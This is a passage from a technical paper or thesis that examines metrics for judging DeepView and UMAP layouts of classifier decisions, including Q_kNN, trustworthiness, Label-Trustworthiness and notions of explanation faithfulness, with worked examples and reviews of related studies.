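The ratio needs a correction for chance when the classes are unequal. Suppose the labels are split 90/10 and the original data have no useful structure, so they score 89.3% at k = 5, while the layout scores 93%, as in the worked example. The log ratio is only 0.04, which makes it look as if the projection changed almost nothing. Balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 80.6%, which gives a log ratio of 0.48.

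DeepView also allows a comparison between the original distances and the finished layout. UMAP receives a table of discriminative distances between all pairs of inputs, and one can compute nearest-neighbour accuracy from that table without running the network again. The layout of the AlexNet photographs scored 79.1%. If the accuracy from the table were near 100%, flattening the data to two dimensions would have caused most of the errors. If it were near 79%, the distances would already have mixed the labels, and changing UMAP's settings would be unlikely to help much.

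## Layouts that score well and still mislead

With k = 5, Q_kNN compares each dot only with its five nearest neighbours, so a layout can arrange whole groups wrongly and still score 100%. The drawings below show four such errors for inputs that lie along a line. The letters are predicted labels, one unit apart, and each dash is an empty stretch of eight units.

| Error | Inputs | Layout |
|---|---|---|
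| Two regions merged | AAAAAA – BBBBBB – – AAAAAA | AAAAAAAAAAAA – BBBBBB |
| One region split around another class | AAAAAAAAAAAA – BBBBBB | AAAAAA – BBBBBB – – AAAAAA |
| One region split, nothing in between | AAAAAAAAAAAA – BBBBBB | AAAAAA – AAAAAA – BBBBBB |
| Wrong distances between groups | AAAAAA – BBBBBB – – – – CCCCCC | AAAAAA – – – – BBBBBB – CCCCCC |

Every dot in these layouts has five neighbours with its own label, so Q_kNN and the neighbourhood hit are both 100%.

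Someone looking at the merged layout would miss that class A has two separate regions. DeepView's discriminative distance is meant to keep them apart, but Q_kNN doesn't measure whether the finished layout still separates them.

The split layouts make A look like two subtypes, although its inputs form one continuous group. With k = 5, a dot's five nearest neighbours can all lie in its own piece if that piece has at least six dots, so splitting A doesn't lower the accuracy. The last layout makes B look more similar to C than to A, when the reverse is true.

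Such splits occur even with very simple data. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 random points over a flat square, with slight noise in a third dimension. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reproduced the square almost perfectly. t-SNE with default settings broke it into clusters separated by empty space. If a classifier gave all the points the same label, both layouts would have a Q_kNN of 100%. Trustworthiness, a standard measure of whether neighbours in the layout were already neighbours in the data, was 1 for PCA and 0.9999 for t-SNE.

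Ros and colleagues propose a measure that does react to changes in relative area, the Warping Index. It divides the layout into triangles with dots at their corners and compares each triangle's relative area with that of the triangle formed by the same three points in the original data. It then averages the mismatches, giving large triangles more weight. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. PCA scored 0.0010 and t-SNE scored 0.7758.

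The Warping Index needs only distances between points, but the direct distance between two points must never exceed the length of a detour through a third. DeepView's straight-line distance can break this rule. For example, between the two ends of a horseshoe-shaped region, a detour through the bend can be shorter. The index would therefore need some adaptation to work with DeepView's own distances.

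### Classes need not be clusters

In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) object to the usual way of judging layouts with labels, which treats clear separation between classes in the layout as a sign of quality. This makes sense only if the classes were separate clusters in the original data, but one class may consist of several clusters, and several classes may share one. If two classes overlap in the data, a layout that pulls them apart scores better than one that accurately shows the overlap.

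In a later dissertation, Jeon (2025) adds that such scores encourage people to rely on t-SNE and UMAP, which exaggerate the separation between classes. Practitioners already tend to like these methods because the pictures look clean, and the scores seem to confirm that preference.

Jeon and colleagues' solution is to measure separation both before and after projection:

1. For each pair of classes, measure how well they separate in the original data (m_X) and in the layout (m_Z), on a scale from 0 to 1.
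2. Record how much the separation fell or rose.
3. Average the falls and the rises over all pairs, and subtract each average from 1.

This gives two scores:

Label-Trustworthiness = 1 − average of max(0, m_X − m_Z)

Label-Continuity = 1 − average of max(0, m_Z − m_X)

Low Label-Trustworthiness means that classes moved closer together or overlapped more in the layout. Low Label-Continuity means that the layout exaggerates their separation.

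The measure of separation must give comparable values in, say, 784 dimensions and in two. Average distances grow with the number of dimensions while their spread stays about the same, so Jeon and colleagues require a measure that is unaffected by multiplying all distances by a constant or adding a constant to them. Adding a constant changes the popular silhouette coefficient, so they use two other measures. Distance consistency checks whether points are nearer to the centre of their own class than to that of the other class. A variant of the Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread within classes with the distances between class centres.

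Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends only on the order of distances, so it would meet both requirements. But its result changes with k, and it would miss all four errors in the drawings.

Distance consistency, the share s of points nearer to their own class's centre than to the other's, can be worked out by hand for these drawings. Rescaling it as 2s − 1 gives a separation score from 0 (chance level) to 1. In the first example, the centre of class A lies in the empty stretch between B and the right-hand group of As. Only 11 of the 18 inputs are nearer to their own centre, so the separation is 0.22, compared with 1 in the merged layout. Label-Continuity is therefore 0.22, a clear warning, while Label-Trustworthiness is 1. When the layout splits A around B, the two scores swap.

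The measures' names can be confusing here. Jeon and colleagues designed Label-Trustworthiness to detect "False Groups", which are clusters in the layout that combine separate clusters from the data. The merged As fit that description, but Label-Continuity falls instead, because merging the As made A and B easier to separate. Both measures detect changes between classes, so they detect a change within a class only when it also changes how the classes are separated.

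Both scores are 1 for the other two drawings, because every point is nearer to its own class's centre than to any other, before and after projection. The Calinski-Harabasz variant would probably do better on these, because it also depends on how far apart the classes are.

Controlled tests support the basic idea. In one, Jeon and colleagues kept a layout of six well-separated discs fixed while they moved the six 100-dimensional balls it represented closer together until they coincided. Scores calculated from the layout alone stayed the same, as Q_kNN would have. Label-Continuity fell, but the version using distance consistency fell only when the balls had nearly merged. In the reverse test, they fixed the balls and moved the discs closer together, and Label-Trustworthiness fell while Label-Continuity did not.

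The researchers also applied t-SNE to 94 datasets with perplexities from 1 to 1,024. Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE considers for each point. Classes that overlap strongly in the data also overlapped in the layouts, but the distance between classes that don't overlap depended mainly on the perplexity. In Fashion-MNIST, pullovers, coats and shirts have pairwise separations of only 0.37 to 0.45 in the original data, and they overlapped in every layout the researchers inspected. Trousers and dresses have a separation of 0.90, but they were much further apart at medium perplexities than at high ones. An overlap in a t-SNE picture is therefore better evidence about the data than the width of a gap.

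### Comparing separation with predicted labels

Neither formula requires true labels. Jeon and colleagues repeated their tests with labels from clustering algorithms and got consistent results, so there is no obvious obstacle to using a classifier's predicted labels. For an ordinary projection, the scores would then show whether the classifier's classes are as well separated in the layout as in the input space.

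Discriminative projections are harder to judge this way, and Jeon and colleagues leave projections that use labels to future work. DeepView, for example, is meant to separate classes that overlap in pixel space, so on CIFAR-10 it would probably have low Label-Continuity with respect to pixel distances. A low score would indicate a fault in an ordinary projection, but here it would show that the network's outputs had influenced the layout, as intended.

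One could instead measure the original separation with DeepView's discriminative distances. If the classes separate more clearly in the layout than in those distances, UMAP has exaggerated the network's distinctions. The distances are between pairs of inputs and don't give coordinates, so a class has no centre in the usual sense, but the input with the smallest total distance to the rest of its class could serve as one.

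### A network trained to keep the score high

Machado and colleagues wanted to know how badly a layout can misrepresent the data and still score well. They modified layouts from t-SNE, UMAP, multidimensional scaling (MDS, which preserves all distances as closely as possible) and Isomap (which does the same for distances along the data's curved surface).

1. Calculate a quality metric for every dot in the original layout.
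2. Train a neural network to predict this metric from a dot's input and position. The real metric jumps whenever a neighbour changes, so it has no usable gradient, whereas the network's prediction changes smoothly.
3. Train another network to place the inputs where the predicted metric is high. The positions must also allow a further network to reconstruct the inputs, and for the first 10 of 1,000 training rounds they must stay close to the original layout.
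4. Link nearby points into a graph and spread the dots with five iterations of a method for drawing graphs.

Training damages the layout only as a side effect, because the network moves each dot separately towards positions that an imperfect predictor rates highly. After step 3, dots often piled up in corners or along edges. After step 4, the layouts looked more natural but contained rings and other shapes that had no counterpart in the data.

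With six datasets, four projection methods, five targets and four values of k, there were 480 settings. The targets were trustworthiness, continuity, neighbourhood hit, the overlap between neighbour sets, and all four together. For each setting, the researchers calculated 17 metrics. These are some of the neighbourhood hits after step 3:

| Dataset | Target metric | Original method | Hit before | Hit after |
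|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neighbourhood hit | Isomap | 0.419 | 0.614 |
| MNIST | Neighbourhood hit | t-SNE | 0.855 | 0.623 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neighbourhood hit | MDS | 0.466 | 0.620 |
| USPS digits | Continuity | Isomap | 0.625 | 0.736 |
| USPS digits | Continuity | UMAP | 0.928 | 0.742 |
| USPS digits | Continuity | t-SNE | 0.932 | 0.737 |

The two ruined MNIST layouts have almost the same neighbourhood hit, and the three USPS layouts end up within 0.006 of one another. The score rose for Isomap and fell for t-SNE because the procedure produced layouts with middling scores, which were higher than Isomap's original score and much lower than t-SNE's.

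Machado and colleagues conclude that their method can often produce a meaningless picture whose neighbourhood hit matches or beats that of a layout from an established method. One of the Isomap layouts became a symmetrical dumbbell after step 4, a shape that doesn't exist in MNIST, yet its neighbourhood hit was 0.425, slightly above the original 0.419. They also conclude that the neighbourhood hit is one of the four metrics whose fall most clearly signals deception. When the method targeted trustworthiness in t-SNE's layout of MNIST, trustworthiness fell only from 0.951 to 0.935, while the neighbourhood hit fell from 0.855 to 0.675.

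These conclusions are compatible, because the warning depends on having a good layout for comparison. A score of 0.675 looks suspicious next to t-SNE's 0.855 on the same data, but it looks good if the only other score available is Isomap's 0.419.

The researchers think such layouts could arise by accident, for example from an unlucky starting position for t-SNE, but consider this unlikely. They didn't test whether the pictures mislead people, but they show that the answer to a simple question can depend on which picture is used. On MNIST, the tightest cluster belongs to one digit in the MDS layout and to another in the altered version.

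The experiments used true labels and ordinary projections, so they don't directly measure how easy it is for a misleading layout to get a high Q_kNN. It is probably much easier than they suggest. The network that placed the dots received only the inputs, so it could group images by label only as far as their pixels allowed. A layout made from predicted labels alone has no such limit and reaches 100% without any training. So when a projection uses the classifier's outputs, the label score may never drop to warn readers of a problem, since the layout can lose nearly everything else while its dots stay sorted by label.

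### Neighbours before and after projection

Measures that don't use labels could reveal some of these losses. Trustworthiness looks for dots that are among a dot's k nearest in the layout but not in the data, and penalises each by how far away it was originally. *Analyzing Quality Measurements for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) gives a formula that amounts to

trustworthiness = 1 − (1/G) · Σ_i Σ_{j in U_i} (R_ij − k).

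Here U_i is the set of false neighbours of dot i, R_ij is j's rank among the inputs by distance from i, and G is a constant that keeps the result between 0 and 1. At k = 5, a false neighbour that was originally the sixth nearest adds 1 to the sum, and one that was the 205th nearest adds 200. Continuity instead penalises original neighbours that are no longer neighbours in the layout, based on their rank in the layout.

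Neighbour overlap is simpler. It is the average share of a point's k neighbours that are the same before and after projection. A random layout has an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), so *Analyzing Quality Measurements for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) also describes a version that corrects for chance:

corrected overlap = ((n − 1) · overlap − k) / (n − 1 − k).

With 250 points and k = 50, chance overlap is about 20%, so an observed overlap of 40% becomes a corrected value of 0.25.

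All three measures change little when a layout splits a group. If a layout cuts the row of twelve As in half, only the two dots beside the cut lose a neighbour at k = 2, and each loses just one of its two. The overlap for the As is therefore 22/24, or 92%. For a row of 1,000 it would be 99.9%. The replacement neighbours were close by originally, so trustworthiness falls very little. This is how t-SNE could tear holes in a square and still score 0.9999. If the layout changes only the distances between groups, none of the three measures changes for small k.

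Low trustworthiness or continuity doesn't always mean a bad layout. *Analyzing Quality Measurements for Dimensionality Reduction* gives the example of a compact core inside a hollow shell. A flat layout can't preserve all the neighbourhoods, but it can still show the core and the shell as separate groups. If a classifier labelled the core A and the shell B, such a layout could have a Q_kNN near 100% but noticeably lower trustworthiness or continuity.

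### The distance that defines a neighbour

All these measures normally define neighbours by an ordinary distance between inputs, so Roberts and colleagues consider them unsuitable for DeepView. If DeepView places a white ship on a dark sea beside a dark ship under a bright sky, pixel-based trustworthiness would count the two as false neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary UMAP layout would probably score higher than DeepView's on this measure.

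Even for ordinary projections, distance in the input space may be a poor standard for judging a layout. Huang and colleagues point out that distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, which makes the choice of nearest neighbours sensitive to noise. If the data lie on a curved surface, inputs that are close in a straight line can also belong to regions with different meanings. A layout may then score high on trustworthiness for preserving neighbours that reflect noise or differ in meaning.

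To address this, Roberts and colleagues instead measure the neighbour overlap between two models' layouts of the same inputs. For the film reviews, the average local overlap between the fine-tuned and multi-task models was 0.5. The frozen model at λ = 1 had an average overlap of 0.08 with one of them and 0.00 with the other.

They then repeated the comparison with neighbours in the original embeddings. The curves looked much the same, which suggests that the similarities between models didn't come from the projection. This check is important because comparing two layouts can't show whether either is correct. They could agree perfectly if both merged the same two regions of a class.

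Another option is to keep trustworthiness and continuity but define the original neighbours by DeepView's discriminative distance. The measures would then test whether UMAP preserved the neighbours defined by the distances it was given. They could detect when UMAP had mixed two regions of a class together, because inputs from different regions would be false neighbours despite their shared label. If UMAP had placed the regions next to each other without mixing them, only the dots along the boundary would have false neighbours.

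### Labels on the neighbour graph

t-SNE and UMAP first decide which inputs are neighbours and how strongly to connect them, and only then draw the layout. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, apply labels to the graph of connections before any drawing takes place. For each input, precision is the share of its total connection strength that goes to inputs with the same label. Recall concerns how many of the other inputs with that label it is connected to.

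Precision is similar to neighbourhood hit, but with weighted neighbours. By itself it favours small neighbourhoods, since an input connected only to its closest neighbour can easily have a precision of 100%. Recall counteracts this, because a graph with so few connections may not link a class's inputs together, and the layout may then scatter them.

The two measures help to locate a fault. If the graph doesn't connect the members of a class, the drawing step can't be expected to bring them together. If the graph connects them well but the layout still splits them, the fault is in the drawing step. For DeepView, one would apply the measures to the graph that UMAP builds from the discriminative distances, using the network's predicted labels as the classes. High precision would still be partly circular, but if the layout split a single well-connected region into two clusters, the split would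 be easier to recognise as an artefact.

### Which measures to combine

No measure discussed so far detects every error, so researchers usually report several. The choice can bias the result if most of them give high scores for the same property. Machado and colleagues grouped their 17 metrics by how closely the values rose and fell together, and recommended a set of eight. The neighbourhood hit didn't fit into any group, so they kept it separately in the set, along with distance consistency. The set also includes trustworthiness and continuity. None of the eight reliably detected the ruined layouts by itself.

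Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025), in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, did this on a larger scale. They produced 300 layouts for each of 96 datasets, using 40 projection methods with varied settings, and ranked the layouts by each metric. They then grouped the metrics that gave similar rankings. The groups didn't match the usual categories of neighbourhood, cluster and overall-distance measures, so metrics chosen from different categories may still rank layouts similarly.

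Their recommended set has one measure from each of five groups: neighbour dissimilarity, trustworthiness and continuity combined, Label-Trustworthiness, stress (the mismatch between distances before and after projection), and Kullback-Leibler divergence (the mismatch between two sets of probabilities derived from the distances). In a test with repeated random draws, picking one measure from each group ranked layouts more consistently than picking at random or by category, provided there were at least five groups. This consistency doesn't show that the rankings are right.

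The set includes Label-Trustworthiness but not Label-Continuity, so its only label-based measure does not penalise exaggerated separation, the error discriminative layouts are most likely to make. For DeepView, it would be sensible to add Label-Continuity and base both measures on the discriminative distances. It would also be worth repeating the grouping on DeepView layouts with different values of λ, to see whether Q_kNN ranks them differently from the other measures or hardly distinguishes them.

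## Does agreement show that an explanation is faithful?

A layout could score well on all of these measures and still not show why the classifier assigns its labels. For example, it might group the ships correctly and preserve every distance that DeepView computed, but not show whether the network recognises ships by their hulls or by the water around them. Whether that makes the layout unfaithful depends on the definition of faithfulness, and researchers use several.

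### Matching outputs or giving reasons

Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021) give the simplest definition of faithfulness in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*. They explain a neural network with a second model, which classifies an input by its similarity to a small set of training examples. An explanation is faithful if both models predict the same class for the input, and the faithfulness score is the share of test inputs for which this happens. A model that serves as its own explanation therefore always scores 100%. Two of the methods in their comparison scored 100% this way, but with few examples they classified less accurately than the ordinary networks.

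If we treat the vote of a dot's neighbours as the second model, Q_kNN is the same kind of score. The main difference is that Iwata and Yoshikawa use separate test inputs, whereas Q_kNN uses the dots the projection has already arranged.

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains an image classifier through concepts, for example that it recognises a bedroom by a bed and a pillow. The paper distinguishes three grades of faithfulness. The most faithful explanation reproduces the model's scores for every class on all possible images. A somewhat faithful explanation reproduces those scores only on the images in a given dataset, and the least faithful reproduces only the predicted class on those images. Q_kNN checks agreement of this weakest kind, even though DeepView uses the full class probabilities to build the layout.

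An explanation fitted only to a classifier's labels can differ greatly from its full outputs. For scene classifiers with 2, 16 and 365 classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted some explanations to the full outputs and others to the predicted classes. In the least restricted version of their method, the average distance from the model's outputs was 0.93, 1.26 and 2.20 for explanations fitted to the outputs, and 15.08, 9.81 and 23.80 for those fitted to the classes. Some of this gap is expected, because they fitted only the first kind to reduce that distance.

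Other definitions refer to the model's reasons. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of formulas for judging explanations, describes faithfulness as capturing the model's true decision-making process. But when the explanation is a function that predicts labels, the surveyed formulas only compare its outputs with the model's. The paper remarks that nothing about these formulas is specific to explanations. They therefore measure less than the definition requires.

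Agreement is enough for some purposes, such as replacing a slow classifier with a faster one, where only the labels matter. A bank that rejects a loan application in the United States needs more, because the law requires lenders to state their principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A letter telling the applicant that the model also rejected the five most similar people would hardly meet this requirement, even if the layout used to find those people had a Q_kNN of 100%.

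### Consistency, sufficiency and the layout's claim

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, divide faithfulness into two properties. Suppose a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that other photographs with the same explanation also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency requires this of every photograph that contains a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". For an input x with explanation e(x), the two properties are probabilities over other inputs x′:

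consistency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

Averaging over x gives a score for the whole explanation system.

To apply this to a layout, one has to decide what counts as a dot's explanation. If it is the dot's exact position, hardly any two inputs share an explanation, so consistency is 100% for every layout and therefore uninformative. Dasgupta and colleagues prove a related result, that one can't verify the faithfulness of an unknown explanation system unless its explanations compress the data. If the explanation is instead "this input lies in this neighbourhood", it applies to the dot's k nearest neighbours. The share of those neighbours with the same label as the dot estimates sufficiency, and the average of that share over all dots is the neighbourhood hit.

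Consistency also has a link to the majority vote. Dasgupta and colleagues consider someone who sees only the explanation and has to recover the label. Picking labels at random in proportion to their frequency gives an error of E_G, which equals one minus consistency. Always picking the most common label gives an error of E_O, and

E_O ≤ E_G ≤ 2 · E_O.

In a region with 80% As and 20% Bs, E_O is 20% and E_G is 32%. Subtracting each from 100% gives the 80% that Q_kNN approaches in the mixed region at large k, and the neighbourhood hit of 68%.

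Both properties measure how well an explanation determines the label, so an explanation that only repeats the label ("the network classified this as a ship") scores 100% on both. Dasgupta and colleagues show that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, has perfect consistency because its feature contributions add up to the model's output (apart from a constant), so the label can be recovered from them. This would be true even if SHAP divided the credit among the features badly.

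This kind of faithfulness score also depends on which inputs people use, so it can fall even if the model and its explanations stay the same. Dasgupta and colleagues mention an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, split a faithfulness score into three choices: which inputs to compare, how to assess the model's response to each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. They developed the scheme for explanations that name or weight the features behind a single prediction, but one can extend it to layouts. Comprehensiveness and feature sufficiency are two scores from their list. (Feature sufficiency is not the sufficiency that Dasgupta and colleagues define.)

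| Score | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The same input without the features named in the explanation | How far the model's score for the class falls | Mean |
| Feature sufficiency | The same input with only the named features | How little the model's score for the class falls | Mean |
| Neighbourhood hit | A dot and one of its k nearest dots | Whether the predicted labels match | Mean over neighbours and dots |
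| Q_kNN | A dot and all its k nearest dots | Whether the majority label matches | Mean over dots |

The first column of choices separates the feature-based scores from the layout scores. Comprehensiveness and feature sufficiency measure what difference a feature makes by running the model on an altered input. Q_kNN and the neighbourhood hit compare different unaltered inputs, which usually differ in many features at once.

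Even scores based on altered inputs can disagree. Suppose a photograph shows a hull and the sea, and either is enough for the network to recognise a ship. An explanation that includes only the hull does well on feature sufficiency, because the network still recognises a ship from the hull alone, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the network still recognises a ship from the sea when the hull is removed.

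Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because an explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and explanations often leave their claim unclear. "The hull" could mean that the hull was necessary or sufficient. A layout is even less definite. Two neighbouring dots might mean that the network gave both inputs the same label, that it did so for the same reason, or that the label would stay the same as one input was gradually changed into the other. Q_kNN tests only the first of these claims.

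They conclude that researchers mostly share one concept of faithfulness and specify it differently for different uses. That is plausible for the scores they studied, which all assess a claim by the model's responses to inputs. It is less convincing for the dispute over whether an explanation should match the model's outputs or give the reasons for them, because the two sides disagree about which facts an explanation has to get right.

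### Two models with one picture

Two classifiers can have the same layout and the same Q_kNN even though they use different features. Suppose two classifiers distinguish apples from bananas. Each fruit has a colour, from 0 (yellow) to 1 (red), and a shape, from 0 (long) to 1 (round). In the sample, the two values are always equal, so yellow fruits are long and red fruits are round. Other features, such as size, can vary, but neither classifier uses them.

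Model A uses only colour, and model B uses only shape:

P_A(apple) = g(colour), P_B(apple) = g(shape), with g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(t − 0.5))).

The pictures are identical for the following reasons.

1. Every sampled fruit has equal colour and shape, so both models give it the same probabilities and the same label.
2. DeepView also runs the models at points on the straight line between two fruits x and y. A fraction t of the way along, colour is (1 − t) · colour(x) + t · colour(y), and shape follows the same formula. Since each fruit's colour equals its shape, the two values are equal all along the line, and so are the models' outputs.
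3. The discriminative distance adds up changes in output and ordinary distances along that line. The changes in output are the same for both models, and the ordinary distances don't depend on the model. The distances are therefore the same for every value of λ.
4. Given the same distances and the same random seed, UMAP produces the same layout. The labels are also the same, so Q_kNN is the same for every k.

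The coloured background doesn't distinguish the models either. In the formula in Schulz and colleagues' appendix, the reference inputs are linear combinations of the data points, and the artificial inputs are weighted averages of the references, so colour and shape are equal in each of these inputs too. The models therefore agree at every grid position, and the two scores for the background are also identical.

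The models differ only on fruits that the sample doesn't contain:

| Fruit | Colour | Shape | Model A: P(apple) | Model B: P(apple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Red apple | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Red banana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Yellow apple | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

If colour and shape are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, both values fall on the same side of 0.5 for half of all fruits, so the models agree on 50% of fruits. An explanation that predicts a label for every fruit can be right about both models where they agree, but about only one where they disagree. Its average accuracy for the two models is therefore at most 75%, even if it matches both perfectly on the sample.

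The example proves that a perfect score is compatible with opposite reasons, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It relies on features that are exactly equal, which real features may never be. If the features were only strongly correlated, the two sets of distances would be similar but not identical, and UMAP could turn small differences into visible ones.

DeepView's layout correctly describes how both models treat the sampled fruits, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what either model will do with a red banana.

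Anyone who can run the models could use this sample to find the difference between them. Changing the colour of one red apple in it to 0.1 would lower the probability of "apple" from 98.2% to 1.8% for model A but leave it at 98.2% for model B. Collecting more fruits of the same kind would make Q_kNN more precise but would not reveal this difference.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of this problem in trained networks. Researchers often project a network's internal representations to a few dimensions, plot them, and infer from the plot how the network works. Friedman and colleagues put the projected representations back into the network and ran it to count how often this simplified network made the same predictions as the original.

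In the first task, small language models read sequences of nested brackets of 20 types and predicted the closing brackets. The training sequences were nested up to ten levels deep. The researchers simplified the representations that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar bracket structures. On sequences with unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

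When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the simplified model with eight dimensions did badly in some cases at levels 11 and 12 that the original model handled well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the projection kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level, and lost finer ones. The coarse features were enough for familiar sequences, so the loss had no visible effect on them.

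Another simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. This simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original. Unlike the projections, this change wasn't fitted to any data, so choosing better data for the fit can't prevent every failure of this kind.

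The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, a component that looks up earlier text, reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. But there was no clear gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code. Friedman and colleagues think that human-written code may offer enough other clues to predict the next character.

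The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They used linear projections and clusters of internal representations rather than UMAP layouts, and didn't compute Q_kNN. The experiments therefore don't show how much a DeepView picture would mislead anyone about new data. But they found that a simplification can match a trained network on familiar inputs while lacking something the network needs on other inputs, so the problem in the fruit example isn't limited to invented classifiers.

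### What DeepView's discoveries show

Schulz and colleagues make a weaker claim for Q_kNN than the one the fruit example disproves. They write that the network's decisions should be "partially represented" in the layout, and they use the score to check how far this is true. After reporting 96.3% for CIFAR-10, they make the stronger claim that the projection resembles the network's classification behaviour very well. This is still a claim about behaviour, and they don't present the score as evidence of the network's reasons.

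Their pictures can also help explain why a network chose a label, and the score doesn't measure this. In the backdoor case, they used the layout to choose an area to generate images from, and those images suggested that a pattern in the corner made the network classify bags as trousers.

On CIFAR-10, one class had a boundary with a complex shape, which suggested that the class was difficult for the network to classify. Schulz and colleagues checked the network's errors and found that this class had the lowest accuracy, 83.2%. This is modest but useful support, because the error rate doesn't depend on the layout.

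The adversarial example and the backdoor are weaker evidence, because the researchers planted both and drew the adversarial example with a larger symbol. These cases show that DeepView can make such problems visible to someone looking for them, but not how often an unsuspecting person would notice them or would see something equally suspicious in a picture of a clean network.

The picture may also have been unnecessary. The 20 backdoored images made up 3.3% of the sample, so someone who opened 20 images at random would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, though they might not notice the pattern. A table of true against predicted labels might have worked better. If the marked bags kept their true label, the table would show up to 20 bags classified as trousers, an unusual mistake for a network that is right 90% of the time. Schulz and colleagues don't report how well anyone did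 with such a table.

Roberts and colleagues sampled 5,000 film reviews, added an adversarial text (a negative review with a random web address attached), and searched for it using DeepView. The DeepView picture showed two areas where the model was uncertain. They started at the left of the larger one, where the background was palest, and the fifth text they opened was the adversarial one. If the picture contained all the reviews, opening texts in random order would find it within five attempts about once in 1,000 searches.

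That is impressive compared with random search, but random search is a weak baseline. The pale background, which shows the model's uncertainty, led them to the right area. A list of the reviews sorted by uncertainty would be a better baseline, because it uses the same information without a layout. They also searched only once, knowing that the sample contained an adversarial text, and the search could have taken longer from a different starting point.

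Another finding in the same paper is more convincing because Roberts and colleagues tested it with a new experiment. The multi-task model had done better than the fine-tuned model on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A DeepView picture of the multi-task model's embeddings suggested that it represented RTE much like MNLI, a larger task of a similar kind, and a table of confusions between the tasks confirmed this. Roberts and colleagues therefore froze an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI and trained a new classification head for RTE. Accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.76, matching the multi-task model.

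This supports the claim that training on MNLI helps with RTE, regardless of the layout. It is weaker evidence that the layout identified the right task, because Roberts and colleagues didn't report the same experiment with encoders fine-tuned on the other tasks. If an encoder from an unrelated task had also reached 0.76, similar embeddings would not explain the gain. The two tasks are also nearly the same, so a researcher might have tried training on MNLI without seeing the layout.

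### Tests that can tell reasons apart

A better test needs inputs on which the possible reasons lead to different labels. For the fruit models, these are red bananas and yellow apples. Adding them to the sample would also make the DeepView layouts more informative. Model A's output doesn't change along the line from a red banana to a red apple, so at a small λ its layout would place red bananas near the red apples. Model B's layout would place them near the yellow bananas. The position of the red bananas would be the useful evidence, because Q_kNN could be close to 100% for both models, as each layout would still group the fruits by predicted label.

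Friedman and colleagues mention a similar lesson from neuroscience. Researchers used to study the retina with simple bars and grids. But some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no number of experiments with those patterns could have revealed what these neurons do.

Shifted data is useful when nobody knows which reasons to compare. A researcher can place inputs from another source, such as photographs from a different camera, on a finished layout and predict the classifier's label for each by a vote among its nearest neighbours. If these predictions are much less accurate than those for new inputs from the original source, the layout is a poor guide to the network's behaviour on the shifted data.

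DeepView's own distance would make this test too easy, because placing a new input with it requires the network's outputs for that input. Placing new inputs by ordinary distance alone would be a stricter test. For each red banana or yellow apple, the neighbours' vote would then be the same in both layouts, while the two fruit models give opposite labels. The two layouts' accuracies on these fruits would therefore add up to 100%, so at least one would be 50% or lower.

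Changing features tests a proposed reason directly. To check whether the corner pattern causes the label "trousers", one could add it to clean bags and remove it from marked ones. If the label changes with the pattern, but not when a similar pattern is added in another corner, the explanation has strong support. One could also add the pattern to shoes and shirts to see whether the backdoor works only for bags.

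The result can depend on the replacement value, as Subhash and colleagues stress. Changing a red apple's colour from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers model A's probability of "apple" to 1.8%, but changing it to 0.6 lowers it only to 73%, and the label stays the same. An altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting partly to the input's strangeness. Trying several realistic replacements helps.

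Researchers can also intervene inside the network by replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input, but they disagree about what such experiments prove. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these methods can create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their methods. Internal interventions are therefore a disputed standard for judging a layout.

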